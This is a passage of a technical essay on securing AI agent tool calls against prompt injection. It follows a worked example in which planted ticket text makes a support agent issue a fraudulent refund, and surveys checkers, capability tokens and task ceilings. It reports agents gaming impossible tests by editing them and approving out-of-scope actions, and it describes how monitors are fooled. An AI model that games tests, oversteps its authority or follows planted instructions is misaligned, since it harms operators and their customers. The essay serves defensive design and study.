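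Fable 5.1's result in the same test is harder to interpret. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts without the probes, and in 38 of the 40 scenarios. But every success came from a request that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had redirected to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have redirected the most dangerous requests, leaving Fable 5.1 with ones that were easier to resist. Which model wrote a call makes no difference to the gate, so the relevant success rate is the whole system's.

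*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, is based on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How small rates accumulate

If each exposure to planted text has probability *p* of producing an unauthorised attempt, and exposures are independent, the probability of at least one attempt in *n* exposures is

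1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the flagship mean of 0.189, ten exposures give about an 88% chance of at least one attempt. At GLM-5.2's rate of 0.087, the chance is about 60%. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 25% after ten exposures and passes 50% at the 24th.

By the same formula, an imperfect intent check helps little over repeated exposures. Suppose the model attaches an acceptable reason to only half of its unauthorised calls (*r* = 0.5). At the flagship mean, the chance that at least one such call takes effect within ten exposures is then about 63%, compared with 88% if the gate accepted every reason.

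Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation. Fable 5's single-attempt rate of 0.6% would imply a rate of about 8.6% after 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 6.5%. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at a hard one add little. Successes can also be correlated across users, because text that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on others with the same set-up. Anthropic gives the example of a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes.

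The expected number of successes is *n* times *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent. If Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1% carried over to the shop, an attacker who filed a thousand tickets like 4812 could expect one of them to produce the refund call. If that call had an acceptable label, it would pay $900, and filing the tickets would cost the attacker almost nothing.

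## Can the gate check whether the declaration is true?

The attacker who files a thousand copies of ticket 4812 gets paid only if the gate accepts the label "duplicate charge" without checking it. To check the label, a gate could compare the declaration with the proposed call or with the call's actual effects (AEGIS recommends versions of both). It could also use a second model to judge whether the action fits the user's task.

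### Comparing the declaration with the call

This comparison would stop a clumsy version of the attack. Suppose the model had called `issue_refund` but declared its purpose as "summarise ticket", which was what the employee had asked for. A rule that summaries never move money would block the call. In the actual attack, the declaration describes a refund, the call is a refund, and $900 is within the range for the declared reason, so the call passes the check.

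Let *C*(*d*, *a*) be true when the declaration *d* is consistent with the call *a*. An attacker who can steer both outputs then reaches

*R*_C = { *a* : *G*(*d*, *a*) = allow and *C*(*d*, *a*) is true, for some *d* }

The check makes a call unreachable only if every declaration that would unlock the call is inconsistent with it. In the shop, "duplicate charge" is consistent with any refund up to $1,000, so *R*_C equals *R*₁. The check also misses the $200 goodwill refund that planted text relabelled as a duplicate charge, because a $200 refund doesn't show why the shop is paying it.

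A call's text can mislead the gate even when the model is honest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command, but what `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. It removes the build folder in one workspace, and the source code and the project's history in another. The declaration "remove build files" matches the command equally well in both.

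### Comparing the declaration with the effects

Observing what a command did solves the problem of the misleading build file, but it helps less with ticket 4812. The payment service would report a $900 refund to ACCT-7730, which is what the model declared. The false part of the declaration is that the shop charged the customer twice, and the effects of the refund can't show whether it did. The billing record can, but a gate that reads the billing record doesn't need the label. Comparing the declaration with the effects would expose a model that claimed to be reading a ticket while it sent money, but only after the money had gone.

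*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent built around this comparison. The software that runs the model rejects any shell command that lacks a declared type or a reason of at least 20 characters. The model chooses from seven types. By choosing `collect-info`, `test-hypothesis` or `verify`, it claims that the command changes nothing. The other four types are `setup`, `change-state`, `revert` and `cleanup`.

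The software compares the files in the workspace before and after each call. If a command declared as `verify` changed a file, it records a contradiction. Commands run in a sandbox with no network access, so the software can detect any lasting effect, and the agent cannot edit the record. An optional guardrail mode also refuses commands that are declared as a read-only type but contain an operation such as `rm`, which deletes files. The researchers left that mode off in their experiment, so what the software recorded did not influence the agents.

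The experiment used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, by editing the tests or tailoring its code to them. The right response is to report the faulty test. Two open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) each attempted 206 tasks. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished, and the agent misbehaved in 49 of those.

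| Model | Completed runs | Misbehaving | Disclosed in a reason | Contradicted by effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 |

The models mostly disclosed the cheating in their declared reasons. One reason mentioned "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The effects check contradicted the declarations in three runs, but it found no further cases because the reasons had also disclosed the cheating in all three.

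The design partly explains the low count of contradictions. In 33 of the 49 runs, the agent tailored its code to the faulty test, always using a file-editing tool. EPISTEME itself assigns the type `change-state` to file edits, so the model declares no type that the effects could contradict. Requiring the model to declare a type for edits would extend the check, but a cheating model could truthfully declare `change-state` and pass.

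Both checks missed five runs. In three of them, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it gave a general reason that did not reveal the cheating.

Bobadilla and colleagues report that the record exposed 90% of the misbehaving runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96%. The benchmark's rules had already identified these runs, and the two human raters judged the reasons attached to the calls that carried out the cheating. A reviewer who did not know which runs had cheated might do worse. The experiment also does not show how many honest runs a reviewer would flag by mistake.

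These agents were not under attack, either. They cheated on impossible tasks of their own accord, whereas in ticket 4812 the attacker supplies both the action and the reason for it. The result therefore supports using declarations as audit evidence, but it does not show that they withstand injection. Even a false reason can help an investigator. If the shop's log records that "billing confirmed a double payment", someone can search for where the agent read that and find the ticket.

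### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues address the timing problem with a system called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there, and holds back the output. A second model then receives the user's task, the session history, the command, and a short report of the files changed, secrets read, and connections attempted. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

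Caper and six existing systems ran on SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, sometimes through injected instructions. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and in at least 14.8% under each of the others. A second benchmark hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Caper's harm rate there was 7.8%, compared with 35.3% for the best of the other systems. Each dangerous task also had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these. Approvers that read only the text, which is identical in both versions, blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike.

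The method works only for local changes. Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse a payment, so Caper runs commands without outside network access and reports any attempt to connect. For a refund, the second model would again have to judge a proposed action without seeing its result.

### Asking a second model

Caper's second model compares the effects with the user's task and does not need a declaration from the agent. Earlier systems made a similar comparison using only text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that every instruction an agent follows, and every tool call it makes, should contribute to something the user asked for. Their system uses a language model to extract the user's instructions and any other instructions that appear later, including those in tool outputs. The model then scores how much a later instruction or tool call *e* contributes to each user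 instruction *t*, from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the scores:

*S*(*e*) = Σₜ *c*(*e*, *t*)

If the total is zero, or below a small threshold, the system blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

In ticket 4812, the employee's only instruction is to summarise the ticket. A $900 refund contributes nothing to a summary, so Task Shield should block it. The two comparisons missed this attack because the attacker could influence everything they examined. Task Shield also examines the employee's request, which the attacker did not write.

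Jia and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The researchers acknowledged that a language-model judge is itself open to attacks designed to fool it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that many defences that stop fixed attacks, including some with model-based judges, let more through when the attacker can revise the text after each failure.

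The judge's task is harder when the employee says "resolve ticket 4812". A refund is a normal way to resolve a complaint, so it contributes to the task whether or not the shop owes the money. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases of this kind at Amazon. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised total is $899.99 in the order record but $1,074.99 in the buyer's evidence.

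One of the defences they tested was DRIFT, which strips suspicious instructions from tool outputs and then checks the agent's calls using a plan, a list of expected parameters and a model that judges alignment with the task. In the runs they examined closely, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 issued 57 tampered calls under DRIFT. The parameter list blocked three of these, and the alignment judge blocked none. The calls used tools the task required, usually with a wrong value inside them. Stripping instructions helped more, especially against obvious commands. Used alone, it fully removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or how to interpret one.

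### Withholding the agent's explanation

If the judge reads the agent's account of its action, a false account can mislead the judge as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker designed to avoid this. In auto mode, the checker is a model that allows or blocks actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replacing most of the approval prompts. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the calls and all tool outputs, so that the checker judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said".

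Removing the agent's messages prevents the agent from persuading the checker that, say, the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing tool outputs keeps out the web pages and files in which attackers plant text. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", the checker sees an upload of passwords that the user did not request, but not the claim that it is for validation.

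Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the checker's input made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, the checker missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The shop could copy this design, but it would also have to remove the `reason` field, because that field is part of the refund call. The checker would then receive a request for a summary and a $900 payment, without the declaration, and it should reject the payment.

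In Anthropic's first published results, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted too little as evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

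Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the checker with people. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. This is a good argument for using auto mode in place of approvals that people click through out of habit, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

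The same article reports a commissioned test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with no additional safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), who has long written about prompt injection, would like more independent confirmation.

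The test also included Codex, whose reviewer can see the agent's messages and tool outputs. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. The difference between the two products shouldn't be attributed to what their checkers can see, because the underlying models had such different rates to begin with. In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that an earlier version of the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads.

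A shielded checker still has to trust the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's input contained the instruction to make that call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but software can also put text there that the user didn't write. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, its instruction reaches the second agent as a user message, so a task that originated in an injection would look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the checker when the first agent delegates, while the checker still has the real user's request.

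### When the request leaves out the limits

Even an uncompromised checker can only compare an action with what the user said, and users leave out a lot. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were harmless but often vague about whose jobs or files the agent could touch. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

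For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs, so a stronger judge could not have found it there. Stronger models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a decision to block.

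The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular user and project. On the same recorded actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

Some of the remaining errors came from how the checkers weighed risk. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. It usually mentioned in its explanations that the action was reversible or small.

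Other errors came from shielding the checker from tool outputs. A command to cancel job 5521 does not show who owns the job. The owner's name may appear only in the output of an earlier query, which the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not see. In a separate comparison across several models, where the scope was stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not see tool outputs and 4% when they could. However, Yang and colleagues did not test injected text in the checker's input, and attackers put such text in tool outputs. The shop faces the same choice with "resolve ticket 4812". The checker cannot determine whether the shop owes $900 without seeing the ticket or the billing record, but reading the ticket exposes it to the attacker's story.

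A checker can get some of the missing facts from a source other than the agent's transcript. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of Apollo's attacks that the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. Similarly, the shop could look up the customer's charges itself, using the customer number stored with the ticket, and give the checker the result without the ticket's text.

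## What do capabilities require a gate to check instead?

The customer number stored with ticket 4812 is useful because neither the model nor the attacker wrote it. Capability systems apply the same idea to permissions. The caller presents a reference that identifies one resource and grants the right to use it. The gate checks that the call includes this reference, so the caller doesn't have to give a reason.

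### Names and references

Tymshare's system used separate mechanisms to tell the compiler which file to write and to authorise it to write there. Hardy saw this as a sign of poor design. A capability "both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there".

Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that when a program receives the designation of a resource separately from the right to use it, recombining the two is likely to produce confused deputies. Anyone could type the file name (SYSX)BILL, whether or not they had the right to use the file.

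A declared intent is a name of this kind. "Duplicate charge" identifies a row in the shop's table of limits, and anyone who has learned the phrase can write it. The gate then combines the attacker's words with the shop's authority to pay out $1,000, just as Tymshare's operating system combined the user's file name with the compiler's license.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, in *The Structure of Authority*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that can both copy a file:

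```
cp a.txt b.txt
cat < a.txt > b.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names, so it has to run with the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) opens both files first and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to those open files. `cat` could do this job without the right to open anything else. The user types about the same amount either way, but with `cat`, choosing the files also determines which rights the program needs.

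A language model can only write text, so it can't hold a reference in the way a program does. Unix suggests a solution. A program sees a file descriptor as a small integer, such as 3, which refers to an entry in a table that the operating system keeps for that program. Another program that writes "3" gets no access to the file. The shop's software could keep a similar table for each session:

```
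session table, written by the shop's software:
  1 = charge 88213, $42, refundable to the card that paid

call, written by the model:
  {"tool": "issue_refund", "charge": 1}
```

The planted paragraph can no longer direct $900 to ACCT-7730, because the call has no field for an amount or an account. If the model writes 2, the gate finds no such entry. The attacker might still get back the $42 the customer paid and keep the parcel.

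### Passing on part of a right

The holder of a capability often wants to share only part of it, or to share it only for a while. Miller and colleagues describe doing this with a small program called a forwarder. If Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to a resource, she gives him a reference to a forwarder that relays his requests to the resource, and she keeps a switch that stops the relaying. After she uses the switch, Bob still has his reference, but his requests no longer reach the resource. A forwarder that relayed only read requests would limit Bob to reading the resource.

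Services that communicate over a network can use tokens for this purpose. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, but not remove them. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

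In their example, a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks and has a secret key *K*. It creates a token from a random number, and later holders add two caveats:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, random number)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation == read")

The original token contains the random number and *s*₀ and gives access to every chunk. To share only chunks 100 to 500, its holder writes the first caveat, computes *s*₁ using *s*₀ as the key, and passes on a token that contains *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The recipient can further restrict the token to reading by computing *s*₂.

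Each token lists its caveats in readable form but contains only the latest code. Someone holding the read-only token would need *s*₁ to delete the last caveat, and *s*₁ cannot be derived from *s*₂. When a request arrives, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain for the listed caveats, and compares the result with the code in the token. If a caveat is missing or altered, the two codes differ. The service then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

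This also works between organisations. For example, an online forum might have a token that lets it read and write chunks 100 to 500 in a storage service for a limited time. Without contacting the storage service, the forum can add caveats that restrict a user to chunk 235, one network address and an earlier expiry time. It can also require fresh proof from a separate login service that the user is "bob". That proof is itself a macaroon and may expire within seconds. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such tokens and analyses several ways to build them.

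Because every caveat must hold, adding one can never make another request acceptable. If *C* is the set of caveats on a token and *c* is a new one, then

allowed(*C* ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ allowed(*C*)

If a malicious holder adds "chunk ∈ {0..10000}" to a token limited to chunk 235, the older caveat still applies, so the token is still limited to chunk 235. A language model could therefore safely write caveats, since an injected caveat could at worst block a legitimate request. The shop's reason field doesn't have this protection, because changing "goodwill" to "duplicate charge" raises the limit from $50 to $1,000. A model's statement about its own action is safe to use when it can only make the gate's decision stricter, as when OpenHands combines the model's risk rating with fixed rules.

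A narrow token doesn't protect the session if the software also leaves the original within the model's reach, because planted text can lead the model to use the original. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it within its caveats. If it appeared in the model's input, planted text could cause the model to send it to an attacker. Miller and colleagues note that most capability systems avoid this problem by keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't leak one by copying text. An agent's software can do the same by storing the tokens itself and attaching them to the model's calls.

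The entry named in the call should also determine which token the agent's software uses, and the call should fail if that token doesn't authorize it. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys, and warn that someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens may become a confused deputy even though each key is distinct. An agent's software would make the same mistake if it tried its tokens until one made the call succeed.

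### Permission and authority

Miller's 2006 thesis distinguishes between permission, a direct right of access, and authority, the ability to cause an effect directly or through other programs. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) apply the distinction to Hardy's compiler. The user had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to, because the compiler would write there at the user's request. In an online discussion, Karp (2026) gives the example of someone who has permission to call a service. If the service updates a database in response, the caller has the authority to make that update.

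In this sense, the attacker who filed ticket 4812 had permission only to file a ticket, but had the authority to take up to $1,000 from the shop. Everyone whose text the model reads has the authority described by *R*₁, the set of reachable calls. An audit of the shop's access lists would not reveal this authority, because the lists include the assistant and the support staff but no customers.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to analyses that consider only the arrangement of access rights. Such analyses had supposedly proved that capability systems cannot support revocation. Alice's forwarder is a counterexample because its code decides whether Bob's requests get through, even though a diagram of who holds which reference shows a path from him to the resource.

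That argument depends on predicting what the program in the middle will do. A forwarder is a few lines of code, and anyone can read it to see when it will stop relaying requests. Nobody can read a language model this way. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of authority and several kinds of bound on it, including behavioural and topological ones. For an agent, the cautious choice is a topological bound, which relies only on what is connected to what. It treats anyone who can put text in front of the model as having the authority to use every tool the model can call.

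### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Miller and colleagues claim that if designation and authority are inseparable, attackers cannot cause harm by naming resources they have no right to use. But they add that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that deputies will never be confused.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, established the limits mathematically. They defined a small programming language in which an attacker's code can run before trusted code and leave values for it to read. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every memory location the attacker wants to change:

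- The attacker's code makes no difference to the final value.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

Rajani and colleagues then applied a strict capability rule, under which code cannot obtain a write reference to a location it has no right to change. The rule stops the attack on Hardy's compiler, but not attacks that influence how a deputy uses a capability it already has. In one example, the attacker writes 42 to a location it can change, and trusted code copies the number into a protected location. They compare this to an attack that injects commands into a database through a web server. In another example, the attacker sets a true-or-false value that determines whether trusted code writes 41 or 42 to a protected location.

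Ticket 4812 fails both of their conditions. The refund depends on what the attacker wrote, and the attacker could not have issued it directly. Giving the assistant a capability for issuing refunds instead of general access to the payment service would not change this. The assistant would hold the capability legitimately, and the planted paragraph would only need to influence when and how the model used it.

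Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities prevent all such attacks under certain restrictions. Trusted code must not contain, or be able to find in memory, any reference for writing to a location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. They call these restrictions "extremely strong" and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. For an agent, the equivalent would be to remove every tool that could do something the people who wrote its input couldn't do themselves, which is close to the rule of thumb that David C cites. The researchers instead propose tracking who has influenced each value, including through the choices a program makes. Full tracking prevents every attack in their model without these restrictions, but it also blocks some harmless programs.

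Some influence is legitimate, and a capability check cannot separate it from illegitimate influence. The amount that Hardy's compiler bills can legitimately depend on the source file the user submits, and the shop's refunds should depend on what customers report. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a piece of code as endorsed, which excludes it from their definition of an attack. Someone then has to decide which influences to endorse, and a gate that trusts declared intent would leave that decision to the model.

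A contributor to an online discussion titled *Confused deputy* acknowledges that few ordinary programs could use capabilities to designate everything, but expects most to be safe anyway. That is plausible for conventional code. An agent's model, however, decides what each reference is for during the session, after reading the ticket.

### Many capabilities in one session

Miller and colleagues recommend keeping track of what each capability is for, as someone might label each key when they receive it. A compiler does this by keeping its references for billing and for debugging output in separate variables. For an agent, the equivalent labels are the names and descriptions of its tools, which the model reads in the same stream of text as the ticket.

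Suppose a session holds a set *K* of capabilities, and *A*(*k*) is the set of calls that capability *k* permits. An attacker who can fully steer the model reaches

*R*(*K*) = ⋃ *A*(*k*), over all *k* in *K*

Every call in this set carries a genuine reference, and the model names it explicitly, so there is no ambient authority. An attacker can still make the model a confused deputy, because hostile text can influence which reference it picks.

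Suppose an employee asks the assistant to work through 50 tickets in one session, and the software gives that session a refund capability for each customer's latest charge. Planted text in one ticket could cause the model to refund all 50 customers. If the software opened a new session for each ticket, with only that customer's refund capability, the same text could refund only one charge. The model would be just as easy to fool, but *R*(*K*) would be much smaller. To summarise a ticket, the session needs only a capability to read it, and nothing the model declares could then produce a refund.

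The software therefore has to choose the contents of *K* before the model reads any untrusted text, and it needs a trustworthy basis for that choice.

### A click that grants access

The user's own actions can provide that basis. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) showed how to do this for apps on phones and in browsers. At the time, Android granted an app's permissions at installation, and the app could then use the camera at any time. iOS prompted the user the first time an app tried to access a resource, but frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading.

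In Roesner and colleagues' design, the user grants permission by pressing a button they would press anyway. A photo app displays a shutter button, but the button belongs to a trusted component called a resource monitor, which alone controls the camera. When the user presses it, the monitor takes a picture and gives it to the app. The app never has to declare a purpose for the picture, so nobody has to judge whether the declared purpose is true.

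The design works only if the click is genuine. The operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, delivers input from physical devices and prevents apps from simulating clicks for one another. An app cannot draw on the button or cover it. The button becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make it appear under a finger that is already moving. A counterfeit button is useless because clicks on it don't reach the monitor. Claude for Chrome had no guarantee that clicks were genuine when another extension forged the click that started its built-in tasks.

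The user also decides when to take the picture, so the monitor takes it immediately instead of giving the app a right to take one later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

Roesner and colleagues examined known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that involved access to users' devices and data. By their analysis, the design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They also studied 100 popular Android apps and concluded that only five needed permanent access to such resources. Some of the others would have needed a way for users to schedule access, for example for regular backups. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) later pursued the same approach on unmodified operating systems.

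A genuine click can still be a mistake. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a malicious game that uses location-sharing buttons as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board. In the shop, the payment service could display a refund button beside each charge, and pressing it would grant one refund of that charge. Text planted in a ticket couldn't press the button, but it might persuade an employee who read it to do so.

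### Five tests for what a gate reads

These designs suggest five tests for any fact a gate relies on to allow a call. A fact that passes all five counts as unforgeable context.

1. The fact originates outside the model, and so does anything the gate uses to look it up. A billing record fails this test if the model can supply any order number it likes. In the session table, the model can choose an entry but cannot create one.
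2. Neither the model nor the text it reads can alter the fact. The chain of codes protects a macaroon's caveats, and the shop's software protects the session table by giving the model no way to write to it. A list of approved accounts would fail if it were stored in a folder the agent can edit.
3. The fact applies to this call and these arguments. If an employee approves "a refund", planted text could use the approval for a different customer. Birgisson and colleagues faced a similar problem with proofs of login, which a malicious service could collect and reuse elsewhere. Their solution ties each proof to the particular macaroon it accompanies.
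4. The fact is still true when the call takes effect. An entry for charge 88213 could pay out twice unless the gate checks whether the shop has already refunded it. Expiry times limit how long an outdated right remains usable, and a forwarder allows its owner to withdraw it sooner.
5. The gate checks the fact on every path to the resource. If the assistant can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the payment service's password, it can issue refunds without going through the gate. Indirect paths count as well, since an assistant with no refund tool may be able to send a message to another agent that has one.

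The fifth test concerns the whole system, so no single fact can pass it alone. The other four can be applied to the facts that the shop's gate might read:

| What the gate reads | Originates outside the model | Resists alteration | Applies to this call | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason written by the model | No | No | No | No |
| A signed, short-lived certificate for a purpose the model chose | No | Yes | No | Yes |
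| The employee's login | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A macaroon limited to one refund of one charge, created before the model reads the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until it expires or the shop pays the refund |
| A genuine click on the refund button for one charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the refund follows at once |

The employee's login is insufficient only because it doesn't specify which refund to pay, so the gate needs to get the charge, the amount and the account from another source.

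## What is gained when the operator or the caller sets the limit?

Before a session begins, an operator can decide which accounts may receive money and how large a refund may be. The person or program that starts a task can also limit what the agent may do during it. Both limits come from outside the model, so text planted in a ticket can't change them.

### A ceiling from the caller

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe an agent system in which the model plans a task and separate software carries out the plan. The model lists the tool calls it wants and notes which ones need results from others. Compiled code then decides when each call runs, and whether it runs at all. For a tool *t* with arguments *p*, called for a user *u*, the gate requires three conditions:

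*t* ∈ *S*

*I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(σ, *c*ₛ)

*C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

The tool must be in scope, the call's impact must not exceed the lower of two ceilings, and an outside service must approve the resource.

| Value | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, *S* | The operator's policy | A list of tools the agent may use |
| Cap on a tool, *c*ₛ | The operator's policy | A shell tool with a cap of 1 can run diagnostic commands but not destructive ones |
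| Ceiling for the task, σ | Whoever starts the task | 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator, 2 for an explicit override |
| Impact, *I* | The tool's author | 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting |
| Clearance, *C* | An outside service | A drone may not enter a zone outside its authorised airspace |

Guerin and Guerin call σ "intent", but it is only a number that the caller sets. The model doesn't state it and can't change it. They argue that a gate would be useless if the model could set its own intent, because the model would be approving its own actions.

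In one worked example, a user whose impact ceiling is 1 asks the agent to delete `/tmp/test.txt`. A deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate refuses the call. The gate starts with the conditions that take the least work to check, so it never contacts the outside service. The user did want the file deleted, but would have to start the task with an explicit override.

The ceiling comes from outside the model and is hard to change, but it applies to a whole task rather than a single call, so an override meant for one deletion also permits any other deletion that the scope and the outside service allow. If several scopes apply, KAIJU combines their tools and uses the lowest cap. Adding a scope can therefore widen the agent's access, unlike adding a caveat to a macaroon.

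The impact rating depends more on the model than the ceiling does, because a tool can compute the rating from arguments the model wrote. KAIJU rates shell commands by matching patterns in their text. That works for an obvious deletion but not for `make clean`, whose effect depends on the project's files.

Guerin and Guerin list prompt injection among the problems KAIJU addresses, but they did not test any attacks. Their experiments compare KAIJU with an ordinary agent loop on speed, completed queries and accuracy on research questions. They also acknowledge that they have not formally verified the gate's safety properties.

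*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about low ceilings. Its gate checks each call against written rules. In the attack tests, it let agents read a customer's records and public data but not change anything, which is close to a KAIJU ceiling of 0. Across five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the share of injections that achieved the attacker's aim fell from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect injections and from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct ones. Some of the remaining attacks needed only a harmful reply, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

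Under the read-only ceiling, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. In telecom support, where tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct injections fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A read-only ceiling would therefore suit an assistant that summarises tickets but not one that has to resolve them.

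### What three frameworks check by default

An agent that has to make changes needs a gate that separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. To check whether common agent software provides one, Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general libraries for building agents, and the third connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

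He looked for a deterministic check of the actual values in each call that runs before the call takes effect and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three frameworks let developers limit which tools an agent can see, but none makes this check by default:

- LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model wrote, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these functions' return values can't veto it.
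- LlamaIndex does much the same. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the software tells the model so and does not treat the request as a security event.
- The Stripe toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions and use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by writing a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's and passing it to LangChain. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and so did LlamaIndex's.

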